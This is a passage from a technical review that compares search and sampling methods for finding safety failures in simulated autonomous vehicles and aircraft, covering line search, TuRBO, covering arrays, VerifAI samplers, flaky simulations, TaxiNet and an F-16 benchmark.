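4. If one end has the lowest score, keep only the half of the path next to it and simulate the midpoint. If the middle point has the lowest score, simulate the midpoint of the longer half and shorten the path around the better point. Repeat this step.
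5. After three steps in a row without improvement, pick a new direction from the best point on the path. If the path hasn't improved on its starting point, continue from the second-best point instead, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

For example, a search with three parameters might start at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and move in the direction (1, 0.5, −0.25). The first parameter reaches its upper limit, then the second does, and then the third reaches its lower limit, at the corner (1, 1, 0). The path is one-dimensional however many parameters there are.

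Ramezani and colleagues compared both methods with standard Bayesian optimization and with a baseline that ignores the score and alternates between corners and random draws. They ran 20 searches per requirement, with at most 1,000 simulations each. Some requirements were so easy that the method made no difference, and others defeated every method. The table averages the falsification rates over the rest, using TuRBO with the confidence-bound rule:

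| Method | 13 easier requirements | 11 harder requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Corners and random draws | 100% | 9% |
| Standard Bayesian optimization | 97% | 16% |
| Line search | 91% | 65% |
| TuRBO | 79% | 80% |

The baseline's figures partly reflect how the researchers grouped the requirements, because they called a requirement easy if a method without optimization could falsify it. The other figures show a real trade-off, with TuRBO the best method on the harder requirements and the worst on the easier ones.

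Six of these requirements had 40 parameters, and they differed enormously in difficulty. The table shows the falsification rate, followed by the average number of simulations in successful searches:

| Requirement | Corners and random | Standard Bayesian | Line search | TuRBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission, no. 2 | 100%; 3 | 100%; 13 | 100%; 187 | 100%; 87 |
| Chasing cars, no. 2 | 100%; 1 | 100%; 6 | 90%; 304 | 90%; 104 |
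| Transmission, no. 7 | 0% | 0% | 100%; 121 | 100%; 242 |
| Transmission, no. 8 | 0% | 0% | 100%; 127 | 100%; 300 |
| Transmission, no. 9 | 0% | 0% | 100%; 75 | 100%; 225 |
| Chasing cars, no. 4 | 0% | 0% | 10%; 620 | 95%; 717 |

In the first two rows, the failures lie at corners or edges of the search space, where standard Bayesian optimization tends to search. In the other four they lie elsewhere, and it found none in any of its 80 searches. So the location of the failures mattered more than the number of parameters. Line search was quicker than TuRBO on the three harder transmission requirements, and TuRBO has a clear advantage in only one row of the table.

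A trust region can hurt a search even with only two parameters. In one benchmark, the failures are near a corner of the search space, and the scores elsewhere lead the search in the wrong direction. On the hardest version of this benchmark, TuRBO, which uses trust regions, succeeded in 55% of searches, while standard Bayesian optimization succeeded in all of them.

In their line-search paper, Ramezani and colleagues mention more evidence that corners often fail. In an earlier comparison, the optimizer SNOBFIT received the same score for every harmless run, which left it with nothing to learn from. But it tended to try extreme values, and did at least as well as Nelder–Mead, a classic search method that received graded scores.

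### How many control points?

With time-varying inputs, the tester decides how many dimensions the search has by choosing the number of control points. Suppose a car breaks its speed limit only if the throttle stays in the top tenth of its range throughout the run. Then p is 0.1 with one control point, 0.001 with three, and one in ten billion with ten. But a search with only one control point can't make the car accelerate and then coast, so it can't find a failure that requires both.

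Ramezani, Donzé and colleagues (2024), in *On Input Generators for Cyber-Physical Systems Falsification*, tested signals described by one, three or five numbers. They ran five searches on each of 44 requirements. Some signals were steps or lines between control points, some were sine waves, and others were pulses, which switch between a low and a high value. The five numbers for a pulse signal set its two levels, period, delay and pulse width.

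With pulses and TuRBO, one number per signal was enough to falsify 33 of the 44 requirements. Three numbers raised this to 43 and five to all 44. But the total number of successful searches, out of 220, went from 165 to 214 and then back down to 209, so the last two numbers made one more failure reachable and some others harder to find. The effect is stronger in the three requirements that the researchers single out as hard. The table shows how many of TuRBO's five searches succeeded, followed by their average number of simulations:

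| Requirement | Input | One number | Three numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam condenser | Pulses | 0 | 5; 126 | 3; 432 |
| Chasing cars, no. 4 | Pulses | 5; 47 | 5; 216 | 3; 457 |
| Gear sequence | Pulses | 0 | 0 | 5; 183 |
| Gear sequence | Lines (constant if one number) | 0 | 5; 212 | 5; 103 |

Finding a violation of the chasing-cars requirement took TuRBO an average of 717 simulations with 40 parameters. With one number per signal it took 47, although the two studies also calculated robustness differently. For the steam condenser, only pulses worked. Its known counterexample keeps switching between extreme values. A pulse can do this with a few numbers, whereas a signal built from control points would need another control point for every switch.

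The choice of shape can therefore matter as much as the choice of sampler, but the results probably make pulses look better than they are. The researchers chose which of the pulse's parameters to vary after trying combinations on 40 benchmark requirements, and a new system may respond to different parameters.

Ramezani and colleagues also measured how thoroughly each type of input covered the possible values and frequencies. Sine waves had the best coverage but falsified fewer requirements than pulses or steps. The researchers suspect sine waves are too regular, since typical counterexamples contain sudden jumps.

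### How each sampler handles a category

A scene might be defined by one of six cloud types, a rain level from 0 to 100% and a time of day from 6:00 to 18:00. Uniform random sampling draws each cloud type with a probability of one in six. A tester can adapt a Halton sequence by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into six equal slices, one per cloud type.

Bucket samplers handle categories well because each option is already a bucket. Scenic's source code shows that its link to VerifAI represents each option with an index number. The cross-entropy sampler keeps a separate probability for each index, so the order of the numbers has no effect. It divides each numerical range into five buckets by default, which gives 16 probabilities for this scene.

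Simulated annealing needs small steps, and there is no small step from one cloud type to another. The search can occasionally switch to a random type and otherwise adjust only the rain and the time. A switch may change the robustness a lot, so at low annealing temperatures the search will rarely accept one that makes the score worse.

For a Gaussian process, the tester has to define how similar two cloud types are. There are three common ways:

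- **Rounding** treats the type as a number from 1 to 6 and rounds each proposal. With a length scale of 2, types 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.88, while types 1 and 6 have 0.04, although the numbering is arbitrary. The search may also propose 2.1 and then 2.4, which are the same type.
- **One-hot coding** replaces the type with six coordinates, of which one is 1 and the others are 0. Any two types are then equally far apart. But the cone scene, with its three five-way settings, would grow from 13 coordinates to 25.
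- **A special kernel** multiplies the similarity of the numerical parameters by 1 if the types match and by a constant c if they don't. With c = 0, each type gets a separate model, so 600 runs spread evenly provide only 100 per model. With c = 1, the model ignores the type altogether. The program can estimate c from the runs.

Treating all types as equally similar is safer than inventing an order, but it ignores things a tester may know, such as that two kinds of thin cloud look alike. A tester could instead replace the type with a measurable quantity such as cloud cover, if that is what affects the camera.

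Trust regions also work in spaces that mix numbers and categories. The region can limit both how far the numbers may move from the best setting and how many categories may differ from it. Ngo and colleagues credit Wan and colleagues with extending TuRBO's idea to such spaces in 2021.

### Covering arrays

If the tester divides rain into none, light and heavy, and the day into morning, noon and evening, the scene has 6 × 3 × 3 = 54 combinations. A pairwise covering array is a shorter list of tests in which every pair of values from two different parameters occurs at least once. Here 18 tests are enough. Each cell in the table gives the time of day for two tests, one per cloud type:

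| Cloud types | No rain | Light rain | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | Morning | Noon | Evening |
| 2 and 5 | Noon | Evening | Morning |
| 3 and 6 | Evening | Morning | Noon |

Every cloud type occurs with every rain level and every time of day, and every rain level with every time of day. The reduction in tests grows quickly with more parameters. Six parameters with five options each have 15,625 combinations, but 25 tests can cover all their pairs.

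If one cloud type causes a failure whenever it occurs with heavy rain, the array is certain to find it within 18 simulations. Random draws need 18 on average, and 53 for a 95% chance of finding it. But if the failure also requires a particular time of day, the array contains the right combination only one time in three. The array also tests each rain level at a single value, so it can miss a failure that occurs only at 83% rain.

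Sim-ATAV, a test framework for automated vehicles that Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues presented in 2018, combines covering arrays with simulated annealing. It first simulates the tests in the array and ranks them by robustness. It then takes the most promising ones and uses annealing to adjust their numbers while keeping their categories fixed, so annealing never has to step from one category to another.

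In the cloud scene, running 18 tests and then 30 annealing steps from each of the five lowest scores would take 168 simulations. Running 30 steps for each of the six cloud types would take 180, so the combined method saves little. With the six five-way settings, the combined method would take 175 simulations, while annealing every combination would take almost 470,000. But the search may drop a dangerous combination because its one test happened to use harmless numbers.

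Neither a covering array nor a guided search is better in general, because they serve different purposes. A covering array tests every pair of parameter values regardless of scores, while a guided search concentrates tests where scores are low and doesn't guarantee coverage elsewhere. The sine-wave results show the risk of relying on coverage alone.

### Parameters that only sometimes exist, and forbidden combinations

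Some parameters apply only for certain values of others. For example, a second pedestrian's walking speed matters only if there is a second pedestrian. The simplest approach is to draw the speed anyway and ignore it when it doesn't apply. This does no harm in random sampling, but a Gaussian process treats two one-pedestrian scenes as different when they differ only in the unused speed, say 1 m/s and 3 m/s, even though the scenes are identical. A kernel can avoid this by comparing only the parameters that both scenes use.

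Another option is to run a separate search for each choice. If a scene has one, two or three other cars with four parameters each, the searches have 4, 8 and 12 dimensions. A bandit algorithm can then divide the simulations among them. The drawback is that the searches don't share results, so anything found about a single dangerous car in the first search isn't used in the others.

Constraints rule out combinations that make no sense, such as two cars in the same place or heavy rain from a clear sky. The sampler can redraw until it gets a valid combination, but this is slow when few combinations are valid. Often the tester can choose parameters that make invalid combinations impossible. For example, if one parameter is the gap between two cars instead of the second car's position, a minimum gap keeps them apart.

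A tester can't just delete the tests in a covering array that contain a forbidden pair. If cloud type 1 is a clear sky, two of its three tests contain a forbidden pair because they include rain. Deleting them would also remove the only tests of a clear sky at noon and in the evening, so the tester has to keep them and set the rain to none.

### What a sampler learns from a rejected scene

A Scenic program can leave some values, called external parameters, to VerifAI's samplers. According to Scenic's *Scene Generation*, Scenic first determines which optional requirements apply to the scene, then gets the external parameters from the sampler and draws the remaining random values itself. If the scene breaks a requirement, for instance because two cars overlap, Scenic rejects it and tries again. VerifAI allows 2,000 attempts by default. If only one scene in 1,000 is valid, all 2,000 attempts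 fail about 14% of the time.

This division can reduce the number of dimensions the active sampler has to search. With 20 random quantities, a tester might make only the three most important external, so the sampler searches three dimensions. The other 17 still change from run to run, so the same three values can produce different scores. A Gaussian process has to treat this variation as noise.

A rejected scene never reaches the simulator, so it has no robustness score. Scenic still passes a number to the external sampler when it requests new values, and this number is 1 by default, according to Scenic's source code. Because the number is positive, the cross-entropy sampler doesn't update. According to a comment in the code, users should set a suitable value for other active samplers.

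Even without updates, rejections can distort what cross-entropy search learns. Suppose two buckets start with equal probability, and the system fails equally often in valid scenes from both. If Scenic accepts 90% of scenes from the first bucket and 10% from the second, about 90% of both simulations and counterexamples come from the first. The sampler then shifts probability towards the first bucket, although it is no more dangerous than the second.

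For samplers that compare scores, the effect of the default score depends on the units. If harmless runs usually leave a margin of 5 to 10 metres, a score of 1 looks like a near miss. Simulated annealing would accept the rejected setting as an improvement, and a Gaussian process would direct further proposals to the same area, where Scenic might reject most of them. If harmless runs usually score below 0.5, a score of 1 looks unusually safe and drives the search away from that area, even though valid scenes there may be dangerous. The rejection may also have had nothing to do with the external parameters, since Scenic could have placed another car badly by chance.

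Setting the value to the average score of past harmless runs would cause less distortion, but a Gaussian process would still record a result for a scene that nobody simulated and become more certain about that area without reason. If rejected scenes were left out of the data, a search that always picks the setting with the highest expected improvement would learn nothing from a rejection and would propose the same setting again. A better solution is a second model that predicts the probability that a scene is valid. The search can then multiply the expected improvement by this probability, so that rejections affect where it looks but not its predictions of robustness.

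## Which sampler finds more failures in driving simulations?

In driving simulations, active samplers have usually found more counterexamples than random or Halton sampling, but no single active sampler has found the most in every comparison. How many more they find depends on how rare failures are, how many parameters the search varies and what the researchers count as a failure. Some of the studies test cars with conventional controllers instead of neural networks, but they are still useful for comparing samplers because samplers use only parameter values and scores.

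### Seven pre-crash scenarios

Viswanadha and colleagues compared three of VerifAI's samplers in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They based seven scenarios on a list of typical pre-crash situations from the US road-safety agency. Two scenarios involve a left turn across oncoming traffic, three involve overtaking, and two involve a pedestrian unexpectedly crossing the road. Each search ran for 30 minutes, and each simulation covered at most about 30 seconds of driving. A simulation counted as a failure if the centre of the test car came within 5 metres of the centre of another vehicle, which is roughly a collision or near-collision.

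The bandit sampler found more counterexamples than Halton and slightly fewer than cross-entropy. Viswanadha and colleagues also judged its points to be more varied than those of cross-entropy, but they based this on a plot instead of a measurement. They report no repeated searches, so the slight difference in counterexamples between bandit and cross-entropy could be chance. At a minute per simulation, half an hour allows 30 runs on one simulator, or about 120 with a fourfold speed-up from parallel simulation, and a bucket sampler can't learn much from either number of runs.

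### How parallel runs delay feedback

Five simulators running in parallel completed between 2.73 and 5.04 times as many simulations as one, depending on the scenario. Run lengths vary because some scenarios end early when a condition is met, which may explain why the highest figure is slightly above five.

More runs also narrow the confidence interval for the failure probability p. The interval was 0.44 times as wide in the scenario with the largest speed-up and 0.61 times as wide in the one with the smallest. Viswanadha and colleagues suggest treating half the width as double the coverage of the search space. But a narrower interval means only that the estimate of p is more precise. The search may not have reached any new kinds of scene.

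A passive sampler picks the same points whether simulations run in parallel or one at a time. When simulations run in parallel, an active sampler has to choose points without the results of those still running. If it runs 100 simulations in batches of five, it can use new results to adjust its choices only 19 times, instead of 99 times with one simulation at a time.

Cross-entropy search with buckets loses little when simulations run in parallel, since one result changes its probabilities only slightly. Bayesian optimization can lose more, because a sampler that always picks the setting with the highest expected improvement will pick the same one for all five simulators if no new result arrives. To avoid this, the program can temporarily enter the model's prediction as the result of each unfinished run, which lowers the uncertainty around that setting and shifts the next choice away from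 it. For the same reason, a bandit sampler can count a visit when the run starts instead of when it ends.

The extra runs from running in parallel can outweigh the delay. In Viswanadha and colleagues' intersection test with five other cars, the parallel bandit searches found violations of one more of the five distance requirements than the serial ones did, whether or not the requirements were prioritized.

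### A bandit sampler that remembers more

The 2021 bandit sampler learns only from the most serious counterexamples found so far. When it finds a new one, it discards what it learned from any that are less serious. In 2024, Chang, Xu and colleagues introduced a version that keeps all counterexamples and weights them by seriousness (*Dynamic, Multi-Objective Specification and Falsification of Autonomous CPS*). Each violated rule adds 2^m to a counterexample's weight, where m is the number of rules with lower priority. If avoiding collisions ranks above staying on the road, which ranks above keeping to the centre of the lane, the weights are 4, 2 and 1, so a collision alone outweighs the other two violations together.

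They also divided each drive into phases, each with its own rules and its own sampler. The table shows the share of simulations that violated at least one rule, with a stated budget of 900 simulations per phase:

| Phase | New sampler | Bandit | Halton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching an obstruction | 31.3% | 16.9% | 10.0% |
| Passing it | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After passing it | 57.1% | 75.3% | 29.9% |
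| Before a lane change | 73.9% | 63.4% | 67.1% |
| After the lane change | 51.4% | 44.8% | 33.3% |
| Approaching an intersection | 99.0% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Crossing it | 98.0% | 95.3% | 93.0% |
| Leaving it | 62.0% | 61.7% | 57.0% |

In three of the phases, nearly every simulation fails, so the results can't be used to compare the samplers. As expected, the new sampler has its largest lead over Halton in the phase where Halton finds the fewest failures. It finds three times as many there. The older bandit sampler does slightly worse than Halton before the lane change but clearly better than the new sampler after the obstruction.

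The scoring mattered as much as the sampler. When Chang and colleagues used one set of rules for the whole obstruction scenario, only 5.7% of simulations failed in the first phase with either active sampler. Halton found more failures in that phase, perhaps because the active samplers concentrated on failures later in the drive.

The result can also depend on whether the budget limits time or the number of simulations. In the intersection scenario, each sample took an average of 8.8 seconds with the new sampler, 11.2 with the bandit and 14.2 with Halton. Choosing a point takes little time, so the simulations themselves probably differed in length. In half an hour, the new sampler would complete about 204 runs and Halton about 127, so a time limit would favour the new sampler more than a limit on the number of simulations would.

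### Bayesian optimization against cross-entropy

*D4+* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) used VerifAI to look for ways a malicious driver could make other cars crash. Four cars drive in a line on a straight CARLA highway. The attacker drives the first, and the other three use adaptive cruise control with conventional controllers. An attack succeeds if two of these three cars come too close to each other while the attacker keeps a safe distance from the car behind.

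In the first tests, the attacker followed one of two fixed patterns, described by three or six parameters. In later tests, the attacker freely chose a throttle or brake setting every six seconds, and the program interpolated between them. Since the attacks they describe run to 42 seconds, this takes at least eight values. Each sampler had 100 simulations for each combination of following distance and speed. The percentages in the table assume that the researchers tested every whole metre in the ranges they give, which makes 800 simulations per sampler for each fixed pattern and 3,900 for each type of free attack:

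| Attack | Bayesian optimization | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent pattern (3 parameters) | 246 (31%) | 185 (23%) |
| Intermittent pattern (6 parameters) | 178 (22%) | 169 (21%) |
| Free, starting from rest | 1,594 (41%) | 369 (9%) |
| Free, at steady speed | 1,840 (47%) | 869 (22%) |

Bayesian optimization found between 1.1 and 1.3 times as many crashes with the fixed patterns, but 4.3 and 2.1 times as many with free inputs.

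Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues offer two explanations. First, Bayesian optimization uses all earlier results to choose each point and works best with few variables, while cross-entropy needs more than 100 simulations. Second, the fixed patterns have fewer variables than free inputs, which helps cross-entropy. But if Bayesian optimization works best with few variables, its lead should have shrunk with free inputs.

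The small budget plausibly explains part of this result. Suppose cross-entropy updates its buckets only after counterexamples, with α = 0.1. If 9 of the first 100 simulations fail, 39% (0.9⁹) of its original uniform distribution remains, compared with 1.5% after 40 failures. A bucket sampler that finds few failures early therefore stays close to random sampling for most of a short search.

But this doesn't account for the attacks at steady speed. Cross-entropy succeeded in about 22% of those simulations, close to its rate with the fixed patterns, which also started at steady speed. So the gap grew mainly because Bayesian optimization did better. The free attacks covered larger following distances and higher speeds, so this comparison is only approximate.

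Another explanation is that the crashes lie at the edges of the feature space. A typical successful attack from rest brakes fully at the start, applies full throttle after about 6 seconds and brakes fully again after about 12. With many parameters, standard Bayesian optimization tends to test extreme values, and Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues observed this in their searches. The cross-entropy sampler draws evenly within each bucket. With five buckets between full braking (−1) and full throttle (1), the top one runs from 0.6 to 1, so even a sampler trained to always pick that bucket would apply only 80% throttle on average.

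*D4+* doesn't include a baseline that alternates between random points and extreme values, which would have shown how much of the lead came from learning. It also doesn't include random or Halton sampling, so its results can't show whether cross-entropy did better than chance.

### When equal totals hide different failures

With the intermittent pattern, the two samplers found almost the same number of crashes, but apparently at different following distances. For distances of 2 to 5 metres, Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues report how many attacks ended with the attacker crashing or with no crash at all. Subtracting these from 100 gives the number of successful attacks, and the totals give the rest:

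| Following distance | Bayesian optimization | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 7 | 22 |
| 3 m | 0 | 40 |
| 4 m | 2 | 32 |
| 5 m | 89 | 68 |
| 6–9 m | 80 | 7 |

These numbers are uncertain. The subtraction gives 94 successful attacks below 5 metres for cross-entropy, but according to the text there were few. Some of those 94 simulations may not have ended in a successful attack. If the numbers are right, a developer who used only Bayesian optimization would have learned little about cars following at close range.

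Cross-entropy also found an attack that Bayesian optimization missed, in which the attacker accelerates away from the other cars and then brakes suddenly. Crashes in cross-entropy's intermittent attacks came after 29 seconds on average, compared with 17 for Bayesian optimization.

### Parameters that the optimizer can't see

Molin, Aguilar and colleagues (2023), in *Specification-Guided Critical Scenario Identification for Automated Driving*, compared Halton sampling with GLIS, an optimizer they connected to VerifAI. Like Bayesian optimization, GLIS fits a surrogate model to the scores of past runs. It explores by adding a bonus for settings far from those runs.

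The test car follows another car on a highway in CARLA and brakes when the gap falls below a threshold. The leading car suddenly brakes hard. The search varied the threshold, from 25 to 45 metres, and the test car's target speed, from 9 to 11 m/s. The specification requires the test car to brake at no less than a minimum rate whenever the gap is shorter than a safe distance, which depends on both cars' speeds and the test car's reaction time.

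In 70 simulations each, Halton found 2 violations and GLIS found 11. If both methods were equally likely to produce each violation, a split this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence, because GLIS by design returned to the area where it had already found failures, so its 11 violations aren't independent. As expected, GLIS concentrated on high speeds and short braking thresholds. The Halton points covered the whole range better.

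More than 25 other quantities, such as the weather, the car model and the starting position on the map, also varied between simulations. GLIS didn't receive their values, so their effects looked like noise in the scores. If a setting fails on one road in five, a single simulation on a random road would miss the failure 80% of the time, and three would all miss it 51% of the time. When they miss it, a surrogate that fits every score exactly would predict that the area around the dangerous setting is safe.

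A tester could always use the same road, but would then miss failures that occur only on others. Adding all the hidden quantities to the search would raise the number of parameters from 2 to more than 27. Simulating each setting on several roads and averaging the scores avoids both problems, but using five roads per setting would cut the number of settings tested from 70 to 14. In any case, the tester has to save the complete scene, because the speed and threshold alone may not reproduce a failure.

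### Guided search against thousands of random tests

*Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) compared a method based on simulated annealing with 11,000 random tests. The annealing method covered 96.8% of the crash scenarios, against 25.1% for the random tests. About 480 (4.4%) of the random tests ended in a crash.

The study sorts scenarios into five categories, and random testing covered between 23.8% and 25.8% of each. This suggests that random testing simply reached about a quarter of a finite list of scenarios. Calculating coverage this way requires knowing every crash scenario in advance. It works well for comparing samplers on a problem that someone has already explored completely, but a tester can't use it on a new system.

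*Dynasto* (2026) also found that guided search works better. The method trains another road user to provoke failures and uses a genetic algorithm to find starting conditions by combining and slightly changing the best earlier ones. With 4,000 evaluations, the versions that chose starting conditions with a genetic algorithm revealed more failures than those that chose them at random, and the effects were large.

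### Counting near-duplicate crashes

Bayesian optimization found 1,594 crashes in the free attacks from rest, but they don't each reveal a separate flaw. When Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues grouped similar attacks for each combination of speed and distance, they found only two or three groups. In the example they show for attacks from rest, the two groups found by Bayesian optimization had almost the same first three commands. Cross-entropy's attacks in the same setting also formed two groups, despite the large difference in total crashes between the samplers.

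Researchers can correct for near-duplicates by counting kinds of failure, but they first have to decide when two failures are the same kind. They can group failures with similar parameter settings, manoeuvres or sets of violated rules.

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) uses the last method for a benchmark of 227 driving scenarios and 19 rules, ranging from avoiding collisions to passenger comfort. It tests a rule-based driving program and a trained one in the simulator MetaDrive. It uses only a bandit sampler, with 30 simulations per scenario, so it doesn't compare samplers, but its results show how much the choice of count matters. In 100 common scenarios with pedestrians, the trained program violated at least one rule in 97.7% of 3,000 simulations. These roughly 2,930 failures involved only 350 different combinations of rules. The figure of 350 is also a rough count,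 since two collisions with different causes can break the same rules.

Counting the kinds of failure gives a kind seen once the same weight as one seen a thousand times. The effective number of kinds also accounts for how common each kind is. It is exp(−Σ q ln q), where q is each kind's share of the failures. For 100 crashes, it is 1.5 if they split into groups of 90, 5 and 5, and 3.0 if they split into 40, 30 and 30. Researchers should report it alongside the total number of failures, because a sampler that found only three failures, each of a different kind, would also score 3.0.

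The speed of a search can be misleading for the same reason. *SafePlanner* (2026) counts distinct bugs in the planning software of self-driving cars. Using random sampling instead of its own method of generating scenarios reduced the number found by 30%, although that version reached its final count two hours earlier than the full method. Removing the genetic algorithm also reduced the number by 30%.

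### Failures caused by the test itself

Some counterexamples result from the scenario or the simulator rather than a flaw in the test car. For example, another car may brake harder than the specification allows for, or the simulator may place an object badly. A search that rewards low scores can concentrate on such cases.

Molin and colleagues therefore require the test car to behave safely only if the other cars have kept to the stated assumptions. In the simplest version, they ignore a failure if another car breaks an assumption at any point. For example, they would ignore the test car coming too close if the leading car braked too hard ten seconds later. In the refined version, they ignore a failure only if the other car broke the assumption shortly before it.

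Badly placed objects are harder to catch in advance. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) checked 23 objects they wanted to place beside a road in CARLA. Seven passed every check of the planned scene but tipped over, rolled away, sank or fell through the road when the simulation started. In another scenario, a vending machine tipped over before any car arrived, so they excluded it from the results.

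### Different results for the same input

Comparisons between samplers also assume that a failure will recur when the simulation is repeated. Bulat and colleagues ran one CARLA scenario five times with the same settings and the same random seed, the number that determines the program's random draws. The runs produced two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The simulations matched exactly until a collision and then diverged. In this scenario, a test for collisions would have given the same result every time, unlike a score that depends on what happens after the collision.

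A test is flaky if it can both pass and fail with no change to the system or the input. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) studied flaky tests in CARLA in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), they found that a third of the scenarios were potentially flaky, with causes including bugs and the rendering engine. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) also lists physics calculations and concurrency, where the timing of simultaneous processes can vary. Results can also vary because CARLA moves pedestrians at random even when the seed is the same, according to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025).

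Suppose a search simulates 1,000 settings, of which 5 always fail and the other 995 each fail 1% of the time because of variation in the simulator. It will report about 15 counterexamples, about 10 of them flukes. An active sampler may run more simulations near the flukes. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that flaky simulations are common and can significantly change the results of randomized searches.

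Repeating each of the 15 counterexamples twice takes only 30 more simulations, which a fair comparison has to count in each sampler's budget. A fluke would fail both repeats only once in 10,000 cases. But the tester shouldn't discard every setting that sometimes passes, because a car that crashes in one run out of five because pedestrians move differently has a real problem. Bulat and colleagues therefore run each setting with several seeds and estimate how often the car fails, with an interval that reflects the variation between simulations.

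Repeating a simulation doesn't reveal errors that the simulator makes every time. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), the same lane-keeping system drove the same road in three simulators. It failed in Donkey and BeamNG but reached its destination in Udacity. A tester who accepts only failures that occur in several simulators will get fewer false alarms, but may discard a real failure that only one reproduces.

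## What do the aircraft tests show?

The aircraft tests range from a taxiing system that failed in almost half of all random runs to a collision-avoidance system for which random sampling found no failures. This range helps show when guiding the search is useful, although few of the tests compare samplers directly.

### TaxiNet

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers a taxiing aircraft along the centre line of a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading error. A hand-written controller turns these estimates into a steering angle. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested the system with VerifAI and the flight simulator X-Plane in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). Boeing didn't tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for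 training, so they had no hints about where the network might be weak.

The search varied six parameters: the aircraft's position across and along the runway, its heading, the cloud type, the amount of rain and the time of day. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the line and up to 30 degrees off course. It had 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the line and had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

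Of more than 4,000 random runs, only 55.2% met this specification, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway. With a failure probability of almost 45%, a random search needs 2.2 simulations on average to find a counterexample, so even a perfect guided search would save little more than one simulation. A random search needs 11 simulations on average to find a run in which the aircraft leaves the runway.

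### A different job for each sampler

Fremont and colleagues used random sampling to find failures, then plotted the scores against each parameter. TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. The aircraft also veered off the runway when it started about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along, where a second runway crosses and interrupts the markings. On cloudless afternoons, performance went up and down with the time of day, which was harder to explain because the picture was bright and clear.

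The researchers suspected that the afternoon fluctuations came from the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the picture shortly after noon. To check this, they fixed the aircraft's position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day, using Halton sampling to spread the times evenly over relatively few runs. They did this once with shadows on and once with them off in the simulator, and the fluctuations disappeared when shadows were off. They also repeated the earlier counterexamples with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. Every run then met the specification, so the network's estimates had caused the failures, not the controller.

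Fremont and colleagues also used cross-entropy sampling to learn where failures concentrate. They applied it to a retrained version of the network that still failed in 18% of random runs. After about 1,200 runs, the sampler assigned 79% probability to starting positions between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway, 16% to those between 1,200 and 1,400 metres, 5% to the first 200 metres, and about 1% to all other distances combined.

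The retrained network did worst on these stretches, but the sampler exaggerated their share of the failures. Only a tenth of random runs start between 1,400 and 1,600 metres. Even if all of those failed, they would make up at most 56% of the failures, not the 79% the sampler found. Bucket samplers are prone to this self-reinforcing effect.

### Why the retraining results don't rank the samplers

Fremont and colleagues also used the samplers to choose new training images. Each new training set was the same size as the original:

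| Training images | Runs that met the specification | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New, chosen at random | 82% | 3.9% |
| New, chosen by Halton sampling | 83% | 0.6% |
| New, with extra images from the runway's start and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

The percentages in the last column measure how well a network drives after training, not how quickly a sampler finds failures. To build the training sets, the samplers picked scenes for single images, without simulating a drive or calculating a score. Halton sampling looks much better than random sampling on this measure, and its even coverage may well leave fewer gaps in a training set. But training also involves chance, so comparing one network per method is weak evidence even about which sampler produces better training data.

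The paper's appendix tests whether images from the distribution learned by cross-entropy make better training data. The researchers took the network trained on random images and trained it further, adding 20% more images of one of three kinds. With more random images, 85% of runs met the specification. With images from the learned distribution, 82% did, no more than before the extra training. With images of the intersection alone, the figure fell to 73%. Knowing where a network fails is useful for diagnosis, but here it didn't produce a better network than adding more varied images did.

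Neither the paper nor its appendix compares how many simulations each sampler needed to find its first failure. Failures were so common that this comparison would have been of little use.

### Noisy pictures of the runway

*SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for checking neural networks by sampling, also uses TaxiNet, but tests one starting position instead of searching for bad ones. The aircraft starts 5 metres from the centre line with its heading 10 degrees off, and random noise corrupts every pixel of the camera image. *SAVER* checks whether, at least 90% of the time, the aircraft is within 1 metre of the line after 100 metres.

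The aircraft failed the test. The toolbox sets the number of samples in advance. It needs 381 samples for an error of at most 10 percentage points with a 0.1% risk of exceeding it, the same number as under the Chernoff bound. The error bound holds only if the samples are independent, so the task requires passive sampling.

### An F-16 diving towards the ground

The F-16 benchmark is a simplified model of a fighter jet with an automatic system that pulls it out of a dive. The system uses conventional control rules, not a neural network. The search chooses the starting roll, pitch and yaw angles, and the aircraft must stay above the ground for 15 seconds. The robustness is the lowest altitude the aircraft reaches.

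Pedrielli and colleagues varied the starting altitude, which makes failures rarer in small steps. For each altitude they ran 50 searches with Part-X and 50 with uniform random sampling, each with 5,000 simulations. The table shows how many searches found a crash. The last column follows from the random results:

| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X | Random | Failure probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
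| 2,300 | 50 | 50 | about 2% |
| 2,338 | 35 | 15 | about 0.007% |
| 2,338.2 | 23 | 6 | about 0.003% |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | probably below 0.0012% |
| 2,338.5 and above | 0 | 0 | probably below 0.0012% |

At 2,300 feet, both methods always succeed. To match the success rate that Part-X reaches with 5,000 simulations, random sampling would need about 17,000 at 2,338 feet and about 24,000 at 2,338.2 feet. Guidance therefore helps more as failures become rarer, and at 2,338.2 feet it reduces the number of simulations needed by a factor of almost five.

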